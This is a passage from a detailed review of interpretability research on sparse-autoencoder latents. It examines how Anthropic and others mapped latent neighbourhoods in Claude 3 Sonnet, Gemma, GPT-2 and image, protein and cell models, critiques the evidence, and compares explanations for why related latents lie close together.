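Templeton and colleagues conclude that distance in decoder space corresponds roughly to how related two concepts are. The examples fit this, but "related" covers several kinds of connection. Alcatraz is in the same city as the Golden Gate Bridge, Yosemite is in the same state, and the Isle of Skye is only another tourist destination. Latents for another suspension bridge or for fog would also have counted as related. By this loose standard, almost any list of neighbours would look reasonable to someone who already knew the starting latent. A stricter test would have people rank the concepts by relatedness before seeing the distances.

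None of the neighbours named in the paper or the summary is about bridges in general. Templeton and colleagues found such latents when they gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and listed the five latents most active on the word "Bridge". The Golden Gate Bridge latent came first, followed by latents for the word "bridge" in several languages, for phrases containing "Golden Gate", for the names of specific bridges, and for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. These latents may also be in the decoder neighbourhood, but the example suggests that the two methods can highlight different related latents.

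The name "Golden Gate Bridge" may also not fit the latent well. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations by how well the text matched the description. Strong activations matched well, but weaker ones were less specific and also occurred for other monuments and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical blog post, estimates from the paper's chart that the name fits fewer than 10 per cent of the latent's activations, and argues that the typical activation has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Even so, the name describes the latent at its strongest, while its place on the map depends on its decoder direction, which is the same however strongly the latent activates.

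### How a region fills up in larger dictionaries

Because the maps combine three dictionaries, they also show how a region changes as the dictionary grows. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two more specific latents in its place, and the largest has eleven. This is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had already seen with base64.

The table compares these counts with the number of live latents, calculated from the shares of dead latents that Templeton and colleagues report.

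| Dictionary | Live latents | Relative to the smallest | San Francisco latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 1.03 million | 1 | 1 |
| About 4 million | 2.7 million | 2.7 | 2 |
| About 34 million | 11.7 million | 11.4 | 11 |

The number of San Francisco latents grew about as fast as the dictionary. If all the growth had come from splitting, the average latent in the smallest dictionary would have split into about eleven in the largest. San Francisco therefore seems fairly ordinary, although one example can't establish the typical rate. The count also depends on which latents one accepts as descendants of the original. Templeton and colleagues describe them as close in direction and related in meaning, but give no cut-off for either.

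Bricken and colleagues had used an explicit rule for a similar question in 2023. They began with three latents for technical writing in their smallest dictionary and looked for narrower versions in the larger ones. For each pair of latents, they calculated the cosine similarity of the activations twice, once over the tokens where the first latent fired and once over the tokens where the second fired, and kept the higher value. They linked the pair if this value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph small enough to draw. One of the starting latents responds to "the" in mathematical prose and makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A narrower latent for machine learning texts makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Some latents merged as well as split, so the links did not form a simple tree. The links support the idea of splitting without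 relying on decoder directions, but Bricken and colleagues didn't check whether the linked latents are also neighbours on the map.

Larger dictionaries also add latents that aren't obviously related to any in a smaller dictionary. Near the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents from the two larger dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has no counterpart there, and its latents closest to the group don't seem related to earthquakes. A ranked list of nearest neighbours always has entries, even when the dictionary contains nothing on the same subject, so the reader has to check whether they are relevant.

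The earthquake latents may be missing because their concepts are too rare. Templeton and colleagues searched for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name occurs in a sample of text. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That threshold is slightly below about once per million words for the smallest dictionary and once per 12 million for the largest. A concept with a frequency between these two would tend to appear only in the larger dictionaries. The researchers do not report how often the earthquake concepts occur, so this explanation is a guess.

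A model can represent a concept even when the map has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. The model may also represent a concept through several broader latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

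The blog post raises the opposite question of whether latents in a small dictionary also appear in a larger one. It compares 22 safety-related latents that the paper lists from the smallest dictionary with those it lists from the largest, and finds counterparts for only seven. A commenter objected that the published list was not meant to be complete, and was 80 per cent confident that a search of Anthropic's map would find at least some of the missing counterparts. A neighbour search could check this by finding the latents in the largest dictionary closest to each of the fifteen unmatched ones, but the commenter said that outsiders could not do this without Anthropic's help.

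### Immunology and inner conflict

The second neighbourhood surrounds an immunology latent from the smallest dictionary and divides into several clusters. Latents for people with weakened immune systems, and for the conditions that cause this, are at the top of the map. The clusters down and to the left cover colds, flu and other specific diseases, then immune responses, and then organ systems involved in immunity. Those down and to the right cover small-scale parts of the immune system, such as antibodies, and then techniques such as vaccination. A cluster for legal and social immunity is at the bottom, well apart from the others.

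The arrangement is easy to follow, but directions such as "up" and "left" have no meaning. If the picture is a UMAP layout, rotating or mirroring it would not change how well it fits the data, because UMAP's loss depends only on the distances between points. The width of the gap around legal immunity is not very informative either, since it mainly reflects a lack of links.

It is more interesting that legal immunity appears in this neighbourhood. Perhaps the latents are similar because texts on legal and biological immunity use the same word, or perhaps because both involve protection from something. To distinguish these explanations, one could compare latents for legal exemptions described without the word "immunity" with latents for other uses of the word, such as in games. Templeton and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the map may be organised partly by wording.

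The third neighbourhood surrounds a latent for inner conflict, also from the smallest dictionary. The researchers came across this latent again in a test of deception. One part of the neighbourhood concerns balancing trade-offs and is next to a part for opposing principles and legal conflict. Latents for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are relatively far from both. In the summary, Anthropic also mentions latents for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22".

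Templeton and colleagues write that this neighbourhood does not separate cleanly into clusters, although the caption in Anthropic's summary refers to "clusters" of trade-offs, romantic struggles and other themes. The paper's more cautious wording is probably more accurate. A neighbourhood can have recognisable themes without boundaries between them, and an algorithm that had to assign every latent to a group would make the themes look more distinct than they are.

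### How strong is the evidence?

The San Francisco neighbours are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The three dictionaries contain about 15.5 million live latents in total. Even if 1,000 of these were about San Francisco, a latent picked at random would have only about a 1 in 15,500 chance of being one of them. Finding several San Francisco latents in a small neighbourhood is therefore good evidence that decoder directions carry information about meaning, at least in that region.

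It is less clear how far this pattern extends. Templeton and colleagues write that ranking by cosine similarity "consistently surfaces" latents with a related meaning or context, but they don't report how often a neighbour is related to its starting latent, either overall or for the three examples. They chose latents that interested them, and latents for famous landmarks and medical specialities may have more clearly related neighbours than most. Readers cannot tell how many other neighbourhoods the researchers looked at before choosing these three, or whether some made no sense.

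Human judgement also shaped the pictures. The paper's list of contributions credits Adam Jermyn with identifying the regions of interest and drafting the annotated versions. The paper doesn't mention a second annotator or any attempt to hide which latents were neighbours. For the 2023 paper, Jermyn had rated how interpretable 162 latents and neurons were without knowing which were which. In a similar test for neighbourhoods, someone would rate how related each latent is to the starting latent, without knowing which were true neighbours and which were chosen at random. The test would need many randomly chosen starting latents to support conclusions about the dictionary as a whole.

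The 2024 paper is also less specific than its predecessor about how the researchers made the maps. It credits Adam Pearce with creating the UMAPs and clustering the decoder vectors, but its text, reposted as a preprint in May 2026, does not state the number of neighbours, the min_dist or the clustering method. It also does not give the cosine similarities of the neighbours it names. Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders cannot train a comparable dictionary on it to reproduce the maps.

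These omissions affect some findings more than others. One could confirm from the decoder directions alone that the Alcatraz latent is close to the bridge latent, whatever the layout. But the order of the clusters around immunology, or the distance between trade-offs and guilt, may depend on settings that Anthropic has not published.

### Neurons or decoder directions?

In its public summary, Anthropic describes the distance between latents as "based on which neurons appeared in their activation patterns". This does not match the paper, in which Templeton and colleagues measure the cosine similarity of decoder directions in the residual stream. The description fits the 2023 map better, because each of the 512 numbers in a decoder direction there corresponded to a neuron.

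The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, and to a first approximation no single coordinate has a special meaning. The cosine similarity between two latents' decoder vectors does not change when the axes are rotated, but the set of non-zero coordinates in each vector can. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The first has one non-zero coordinate and the second has two. If we rotate the axes so that the second vector becomes (1, 0), the first becomes (0.6, −0.8). Their similarity is still 0.6, but now the first vector has two non-zero coordinates and the second has one.

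Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with neurons. For each latent in a random sample from the smallest dictionary, they looked for the neuron in any earlier layer whose activity was most closely correlated with it. For 82 per cent of the latents, the best correlation was 0.3 or lower, and the best-matching neurons seldom resembled the latents in meaning. They note that 0.3 is still far above chance, since the best match in a simulation with random data stayed below 0.02. Neurons and latents are evidently not independent, but this comparison was based on their activity and was not used to make the maps.

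Nearby latents need not be active at the same time, as the Arabic latents show, although a reader could easily take "activation patterns" in the summary to mean that they are.

Anthropic also suggests in the summary that the arrangement of concepts might be the source of Claude's ability to make analogies and metaphors. The paper contains no experiment on this. Its steering experiments changed individual latents but did not test whether the model uses the distances between them. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether concepts the model links in analogies have closer decoder directions than other plausible pairs, and whether changing those directions makes the analogies worse.

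## What do maps of other models show?

Outsiders cannot reproduce Anthropic's maps, but anyone can download GPT-2 Small or Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries already trained for them. Researchers have used these to measure what Templeton and colleagues described through examples. Others have mapped dictionaries for models of images, proteins and living cells. Related latents often lie close together in these dictionaries too. The maps differ in how much of a dictionary falls into groups, and in whether latents that fire together have similar decoder directions.

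### Small shapes and overall shape in Gemma 2 2B

*The Geometry of Concepts* examines Gemma 2 2B at three scales, which the researchers playfully name after atoms, brains and galaxies.

The atom scale concerns sets of four vectors that form parallelograms or trapezoids, which the researchers call crystals. In a well-known example from older language models, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four vectors form a parallelogram. If the two steps point the same way but differ in length, the shape is a trapezoid. Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern might form one, with each step leading from a country to its capital. The researchers looked for crystals by calculating the difference between every pair of decoder directions and grouping similar differences, but found mostly noise.

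The researchers then examined Gemma's own activations for pairs of words with a known relation. The shapes were distorted there too, partly by directions unrelated to meaning. One mainly tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names. After they removed such directions with linear discriminant analysis, the word pairs formed much tighter groups. This method is designed to separate groups whose labels are already known, so some tightening was to be expected. The improvement was also in activations, so it does not show that decoder directions form crystals.

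At the galaxy scale, the whole cloud of decoder directions is wider along some axes than others. The variance along successive axes falls roughly as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 in layer 12, near the middle of the model, and −0.24 in layer 0, so the variance along the hundredth axis is 11 per cent of that along the first in layer 12 and 33 per cent in layer 0. Directions in the middle of the model are therefore concentrated in fewer dimensions, and a given cosine similarity is probably less remarkable there than in layer 0.

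The researchers also conclude that the directions are strongly clustered, especially in the middle layers. But their account of the layers is inconsistent, because they define a measure that rises with clustering and then cite its lower values in the middle layers as a sign of stronger clustering.

### Do latents that fire together lie close together?

The brain scale lies between these two. In animal brains, neurons with related functions often sit in the same region, and *The Geometry of Concepts* examines whether the same is true of latents. It counts latents as related if they tend to fire in the same stretch of text, whereas Anthropic's researchers had judged relatedness by reading what each latent responds to. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that decoder similarity and joint activity can vary independently, so any link between them is an empirical finding.

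The researchers ran 50,000 documents through Gemma, cut them into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which of about 16,000 latents from layer 12 fired in each block. Two latents could therefore count as firing together without ever firing on the same token. For each pair, the researchers calculated several measures of association. The one that best matched the geometry was the phi coefficient:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √[(m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀)]

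Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both latents fire, m₁₀ the number in which only the first fires, m₀₁ the number in which only the second fires, and m₀₀ the number in which neither fires. Suppose each of two latents fires in 100 out of 1,000 blocks. If they were independent, both would fire in about ten blocks, and φ would be 0. If both fire in 50, φ is (50 × 850 − 50 × 50) / 90,000, or 0.44.

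A clustering algorithm then used only these coefficients to divide the latents into groups, which the researchers call lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English lobe split roughly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. The lobes occupied largely separate regions on a flat map made with t-SNE, a projection algorithm similar in purpose to UMAP.

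The researchers did not rely on the picture, and tested the link in two ways:

- They grouped the latents again, this time by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than when they randomly shuffled the labels of the second grouping.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on the 20 per cent of latents that they had held back. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions.

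Chance clearly does not explain the link, but these figures do not measure how strong it is. With 16,000 latents in two equal groups, the agreement score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.00006 under shuffling. A score of 0.06, which is close to no agreement, would therefore be more than 900 standard deviations above chance.

Their comparison of cosine similarities with phi coefficients is more useful for reading a neighbourhood. In layer 12, latents with a higher cosine similarity to a given latent also had higher phi coefficients with it, and close neighbours had higher coefficients than randomly chosen latents. The pattern was weaker in layer 0. Many latents in early layers respond to a single token, so their neighbours may share a word form rather than a subject.

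The link looks weaker in DINOv2, an image model from Meta. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on it and compared how often pairs of latents were active together with how similar their decoder directions were. The correlation was 0.28, so one measure accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance in the other. When they drew lines on a UMAP picture between the latents most often active together, the lines formed a tangle across the whole map.

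Two models of cell biology gave an even weaker result. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, which learn from records of gene activity in single cells. Every UMAP plot of the decoder directions was a shapeless cloud. Kendiukhov then linked latents that were active on the same gene in the same cell more often than chance would predict. The linked latents formed 141 modules across Geneformer's 18 layers, with themes such as cell division, immune signalling and metabolism. Decoder directions hardly reflected these modules, since latents in the same module were only 0.075 standard deviations more similar than latents in different modules.

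Kendiukhov attributes this to the decoder directions being almost at right angles to one another and spread nearly evenly in all directions. Part of the evidence is an average cosine similarity of 0.0007, but positive and negative values cancel out in that average. The average absolute cosine similarity in Geneformer is between 0.033 and 0.040, depending on the layer. Random directions in its 1,152 dimensions would give about 0.024, so the spread is less even than Kendiukhov suggests. The modules also average almost 600 latents each, so a few tight families inside them would barely change the comparison.

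These results may be compatible with the lobes in Gemma. A correlation of 0.28 is weak for predicting any one pair, but over thousands of latents it could produce regions that differ in subject. The span of text also matters, because Fel and colleagues and Kendiukhov required two latents to be active at the same position, whereas activity within the same block of 256 tokens mostly reflects a shared topic. The latents for Arabic script in Anthropic's first map would often be active in the same block but rarely at the same position, because they respond to different tokens of the same text.

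### How much of a dictionary falls into clusters?

Unlike a division into two or three lobes, HDBSCAN doesn't have to assign every latent to a group, so it can show how many latents belong to dense groups. One team applied it layer by layer to the decoder directions of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and found a number of clusters that were easy to interpret.

In GPT-2 Small, a cluster in layer 0 contained 17 latents for compass directions, including separate ones for "northern" and "southern". A cluster in layer 5 contained latents for the days of the week and one for "yesterday". Another cluster had five latents for different uses of the word "side", and a similar one covered "points" meaning percentages, scores and directions. The last two suggest that latents can cluster because they share a word, even when its meanings differ, as may have happened with "immunity" on Anthropic's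 map.

However, HDBSCAN left most latents out of any cluster. It classed more than 90 per cent of Gemma's latents as noise in every layer, and even in GPT-2 Small's best layer it put only about 35 per cent of latents in clusters. The team had hoped that the noise group would collect latents of little interest, such as those that fire on the marker at the start of a text, but the group contained most of the dictionary, so it was no use as a filter.

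The noise rates probably reflect the method as much as the dictionaries. The team ran HDBSCAN on the full decoder directions, where points are thinly spread, rather than on a ten-dimensional layout like Anthropic's. The thin spread may also explain why Gemma did worse than GPT-2 Small, since Gemma's dictionaries had about 16,000 latents in 2,304 dimensions, compared with about 25,000 in 768 for GPT-2 Small.

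The team picked out the readable clusters as examples, so we can't tell from them what share of all clusters make sense. The team also tried two other clustering methods, with mixed results.

### Two loose groups in GPT-2 Small

Another team looked for much larger divisions in GPT-2 Small, based on which dimensions the latents use. They worked with encoder rather than decoder directions. They rotated the axes to match the main patterns in the encoder matrix, squared each latent's coordinates, and used UMAP to put latents with similar squared coordinates next to each other in a line.

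This differs from cosine similarity because squaring removes the signs. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both become (0.36, 0.64), so the method treats them as identical even though their cosine similarity is −0.28.

Two groups emerged, with a fuzzy boundary. About 25 per cent of the latents mostly used one quarter of the dimensions, and the other 75 per cent mostly used the rest. When the researchers read latents from each group, those in the smaller group seemed to fire on a narrower range of tokens. To check this, they calculated an effective number of tokens for each latent:

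m = exp(−Σᵥ pᵥ ln pᵥ)

where pᵥ is the share of the latent's average squared activity that falls on token v. A latent equally active on k different tokens has m = k. In the smaller group, m was below about 100 for every latent, while some latents in the larger group reached 1,000.

The latents in the smaller group also had longer encoder vectors, and the team notes that this difference could have helped the method separate the groups, so it is uncertain whether GPT-2 Small itself has two separate spaces. The token counts are better evidence that the groups respond to different things, because the counts were not used to form the groups.

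### A chat model's dictionary

Goodfire's map covers a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. Goodfire trained the autoencoder only on chat data, so the islands away from the main mass hold latents for repeated parts of a chat, such as the statement of the model's knowledge cutoff date, as well as latents for formatting tokens.

Goodfire suggests that the islands may come from unusually long vectors or from memorisation. The model and the autoencoder may have memorised text that appears in every chat, and may represent it differently from ordinary content. Goodfire tested neither idea. As a first test, one could compare the islands with the same latents' nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, to see whether the latents are also isolated in the original space.

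In the main mass, Goodfire identified clusters for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, programming and physics, and a large one for sounds and individual characters. Another cluster contained placeholders for names, names in citations and name prefixes, which have a similar role in a text but not the same subject. Some latents seemed to distinguish finely between types of behaviour, though Goodfire had not checked whether steering them had distinct effects. The examples are similar to Anthropic's, and neither company reported how often neighbouring latents are related.

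### Image models

Maps of image models have the advantage that researchers already knew some of the families to expect. They had sorted units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, into families such as curve detectors. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) looked for these families on two maps of the same layer.

One map showed the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and the other showed those of a group crosscoder, which takes the activation for an image and learns to reconstruct the activations for 32 rotated and mirrored versions of it. Each crosscoder latent therefore has 32 blocks of decoder weights, one for each version. On the crosscoder's map, latents formed distinct clusters that largely matched the known families, and the cluster for divots and corners was ordered from angular shapes to curved ones.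 The ordinary autoencoder's map had meaningful structure within families, for instance among the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less clear.

The two maps differ in their distance measure as well as their dictionary. For the crosscoder, Gorton calculated the cosine similarity of two latents under every rotation and reflection and kept the highest value, so two curve detectors with different orientations count as almost identical. The ordinary map used plain cosine similarity, which can place the same detectors far apart. Gorton compared the maps by eye, and the clearer families may come partly from the change in measure.

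Image dictionaries may also contain more duplicates. Michaud and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder with 7,680 latents on the same InceptionV1 layer. A meaningful fraction of the latents had a very high cosine similarity to their nearest neighbour, which was rare in the Gemma dictionaries. The researchers warn that these latents could be copies, because their sparsity penalty does little to discourage copying. A tight clump on such a map may therefore represent a single feature repeated several times.

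Fel and colleagues used their DINOv2 map to find out whether different tasks rely on different latents. They coloured each latent by its importance for classifying images, for dividing them into regions and for estimating depth. Classification drew on latents all over the map, while the other two tasks used more compact areas. The 50 most important latents for dividing images into regions all responded to object edges and formed a tight cluster.

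The researchers then checked this finding without the layout. The 100 most important latents for each task had decoder directions that were more similar to each other than those of random sets from the same dictionary. This is much stronger evidence for task-related regions than the colours on the picture.

They also found related latents in almost opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts or for vertical and horizontal lines. A search by cosine similarity would rank the opposite latent last, even though it may be the one most closely related to the starting latent.

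### Maps of protein and suicide-risk models

In biology, expert databases offer an independent check on what latents mean. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained dictionaries of 10,240 latents on ESM-2, a model from Meta that reads proteins as strings of amino acids. They mapped the decoder vectors with UMAP, clustered them with HDBSCAN and compared the latents with Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins.

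One cluster contained latents for kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Three of these latents responded to slightly different parts of the site where the kinase binds its target. Another cluster had three latents for barrel-shaped proteins. One identified a family of bacterial receptors almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 out of 1. The other two also fired on other barrels and scored 0.79 and 0.61 for the same family. Broad and narrow latents for a subject can evidently be neighbours within a single dictionary, as well as on maps that combine dictionaries of several sizes.

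Fewer than 20 per cent of latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and Simon and Zou used the map to interpret latents that didn't. One cluster without a matching concept responded to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars. A latent from this cluster suggested binding sites that Swiss-Prot does not list, although these still need confirmation. Dictionaries trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights had latents for individual amino acids but none that matched the biological concepts. The latents' meanings therefore depend on what the model learned, but this control doesn't show whether the clustering does too.

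Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used maps to compare two versions of a small language model that detects suicide risk in Reddit posts. One was trained on real posts, and the other on a mixture of real posts and posts written by ChatGPT to cover neglected topics. For each version, they mapped 4,096 decoder directions with UMAP and coloured each latent by the topic that activated it most on average. With the added posts, more latents responded mainly to topics such as immigration, perfectionism and family issues, and these latents often formed more compact groups.

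UMAP pictures depend on the settings, so the researchers added a numerical comparison. For each topic, they measured the cosine distance between the model's average representation of posts on that topic and its average representation of unrelated Reddit posts. The distance rose for 11 of 13 topics, including from 0.18 to 0.51 for relationship problems.

This comparison is about texts, so it cannot confirm that the latents for a topic have similar decoder directions. The increase may also have occurred partly because the second version learned to tell ChatGPT's writing from that of Reddit users. The test posts on each topic were synthetic, while the unrelated posts were real, and only the second version had trained on synthetic posts. A better test of the claim about the map would compare the decoder similarities of same-topic latents with those of random sets, as Fel and colleagues did.

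### What recurs across models

Small families with a narrow subject appear in models of text, images and proteins, even though the researchers used different kinds of autoencoder. The two cell models are the main exception. Families also occur at several layers of the same model. GPT-2 Small, for example, has a family for compass directions in layer 0 and one for days of the week in layer 5.

It is less clear how tightly these families are organised. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures how many dimensions are needed to capture 80 per cent of the variance within each cluster of at least four decoder directions in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. The median cluster had 2.18 times as many latents as dimensions in GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many in Mistral.

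They take this as evidence that several latents share a low-dimensional structure. But the count ignores a fifth of the variance, so even a cluster with no such structure, whose members were all equally far apart, would give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5. GPT-2's ratio is well above this range, but Mistral's is only slightly above it.

Decoder similarity also misses some families of latents. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) compares clusters based on decoder directions with clusters based on which tokens occur together around a latent's activations. Only the token-based method recovered a group of latents dominated by alphabetic tokens. Such latents made up only about half of that cluster, and people had not yet checked the families.

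The large-scale arrangement varies much more. Gemma's latents divide by subject, GPT-2 Small's by the variety of tokens they respond to, and Fel and colleagues found no clear modules in DINOv2. Each team also used a different method, so we cannot tell how much of this variation comes from the models. A fairer comparison would apply the shuffled-label test from *The Geometry of Concepts* to the DINOv2 and Geneformer dictionaries, counting two latents as active together when both fire in the same image or cell.

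## Why do latents with related meanings lie close together?

Superposition on its own does not predict meaningful neighbourhoods. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features spread out as evenly as possible because overlapping directions interfere with each other. If language models did the same, a latent's nearest neighbours would be arbitrary. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that a UMAP plot of feature directions would be "a random mess" if a list of features and their activity captured all the important structure. Bricken and colleagues likewise concluded from the clusters they found that the account based on toy networks lacked something crucial.

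The table lists four possible explanations. The last one involves token embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token before the first layer.

| Explanation | Why directions are close | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared outputs | Related latents call for similar predictions, so the model writes similar vectors | Latents with similar effects are close even if they never fire together |
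| Correlated activity | Related concepts occur together, and overlapping directions save space | Close latents tend to fire together |
| Cutting | The autoencoder divides one direction, curve or surface into pieces | Close latents cover adjacent cases and seldom fire together |
| Inherited structure | The text or the token embeddings already contain the arrangement | A model with random weights has similar neighbourhoods |

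### Shared outputs

Bricken and colleagues suspect that latents lie close together mainly because they have similar effects on the model's output. A latent that fires on full stops should promote tokens that begin with a space and a capital letter. If several latents fire on full stops in different kinds of text, they should all promote much the same tokens, so the model may produce similar neuron activity for each.

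The main example is a pair of base64 latents, one for letters and one for digits. They promote largely the same tokens, but the digit latent promotes digits much less. This is because the tokenizer normally merges two digits in a row into a single token, so a lone digit is seldom followed by another.

In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the scores of possible next tokens is approximately Mw, where w is its decoder direction and M is a matrix shared by all latents. Nearly identical directions therefore have nearly identical effects, whatever made them close, so similar outputs among neighbours do not confirm the explanation. Latents with similar effects need not have similar directions, however, because the output of the layer's 512 neurons passes through a channel only 128 numbers wide, and directions can differ along at least 384 dimensions without affecting the scores. The closeness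 of the base64 latents is therefore a real finding, although cutting could also account for it.

A stricter test would be to find latents that promote the same tokens in unrelated texts and check whether they are unusually close. This would need a good measure of how similar their outputs are. Bricken and colleagues compared the Arabic latents of two separately trained models and found a correlation of 0.91 between their activity, but only 0.23 between their effects on all tokens. Many small, apparently random effects on irrelevant tokens had obscured the important ones. A measure based on the token that actually came next agreed much better with activity, but it weights each effect by the latent's activity, which accounts for some of the agreement.

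### Correlated activity

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied correlated features in a small autoencoder. They cut Wikipedia text into passages and recorded which of 10,000 common words each passage contained. The autoencoder had to compress each passage's record into m numbers and recover it from them. This autoencoder stands in for the language model, not for a dictionary of latents, because it compresses its input.

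The autoencoder gives each word i a vector wᵢ. If xᵢ is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, the reconstruction is

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum is the interference from other words. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so "December" is evidence for "Christmas", and a positive dot product between their vectors helps to recover "Christmas". When "Christmas" is absent, a negative offset bᵢ and the ReLU can remove the false signal. If the two words occurred independently, interference between them would be noise, and their vectors would ideally be at a right angle.

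Overlap also allows smaller weights. Recovering every word separately requires each vector to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. A solution that uses only the m strongest co-occurrence patterns needs a total of m. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours overlap.

With m at 200, the word vectors formed distinct clusters in a UMAP plot, including clusters of verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with m at 800, but became distinct again when the researchers added weight decay. With m at 1,000, the months formed a circle in calendar order, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they occur with. The researchers also measured directly whether overlap helps. For 81 per cent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the autoencoder recovered the word better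 from the whole passage than from the word alone.

The arrangement also depends on the number of dimensions available, m. As m grew, the directions for the months moved closer to right angles with one another, while Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. A group of concepts might therefore be close together in a small language model and farther apart in a large one, even if both learned from the same text.

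Language models also have limited space, and their developers often train them with weight decay, so the same pressure to overlap correlated features may well apply. But it does not explain the base64 latents. If two latents each fire on a share p of tokens but never on the same one, their correlation is −p/(1 − p), which is about −0.001 when each fires on one token in a thousand. The pressure would leave such a pair at roughly a right angle. The two latents fire in the same passages, but the model has a separate activation for each token, and overlap only helps when both features are present in the same activation.

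Another experiment by Prieto and colleagues shows that correlation isn't necessary for an orderly arrangement. They trained a network to state the direction from one US city to another, using 1,000 cities. Each pair appeared only once, so the data contained no pattern of cities occurring together. Even so, the researchers could predict the coordinates of held-out cities from the network's city vectors with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when they kept only the vector directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed only those directions.

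Two neighbouring cities lie in the same direction from almost every other city, so the correct answers for them are almost the same. The experiment therefore supports the idea that shared outputs can create neighbourhoods without correlated activity, at least in a toy network.

### Pieces of one direction or curve

Close latents can also result from how a sparse autoencoder divides the model's activations. Suppose b, d and l are orthogonal unit vectors, and a model marks base64 text by adding b, plus 0.5d for digits or 0.5l for letters. A dictionary could have one latent per direction and use two for each token, with activities of 1 and 0.5. Or it could have two close latents, one along b + 0.5d and the other along b + 0.5l, and use one for each token.

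Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. The sparsity penalty before weighting is 1.5 for the separate latents and √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 for the combined ones, so training favours the combined latents. The two combined latents have a cosine similarity of 1/1.25 = 0.8, so they lie close together even though the model's three directions are all at right angles.

Bricken and colleagues consider this possibility for their many latents for "the" in different subjects. They accept that the penalty may make the dictionary form too many such combinations, but think that the model probably forms some of them itself. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add the scores for words that follow "the" to the scores for words common in physics. A dedicated representation of "the" in physics allows sharper predictions. The growth in San Francisco latents on Anthropic's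 map fits either view, because a larger dictionary could be creating finer divisions of its own or recovering finer distinctions that the model makes.

A model may also represent a concept as a continuous curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives days of the week as a possible example. If the model represents midnight on Tuesday as between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous curve. The vectors for nearby points on such a curve are nearly parallel, so if an autoencoder assigns those points to different latents, the latents will be close neighbours.

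Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle. The loss kept falling as the number of latents grew into the dozens and each covered a shorter arc. If n latents are evenly spaced around a circle, adjacent ones have a cosine similarity of cos(360°/n), which is 0 for 4 latents, 0.71 for 8 and 0.97 for 24. Dividing a circle very finely should therefore give many latents a near-duplicate neighbour. Such neighbours are rare in the Gemma dictionaries that Michaud and colleagues measured, but fairly common in their InceptionV1 dictionary.

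Further experiments on artificial data suggest why dictionaries may rarely divide a curve finely among many latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss. Real representations may vary in this way, since a concept can be strongly or weakly present. If dictionaries did keep dividing a curve, its latents could dominate a map. In a simulation with one such curve and many separate features, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features and used the rest of its latents on the curve. Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real dictionaries behave like this.

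### Concept manifolds in Llama

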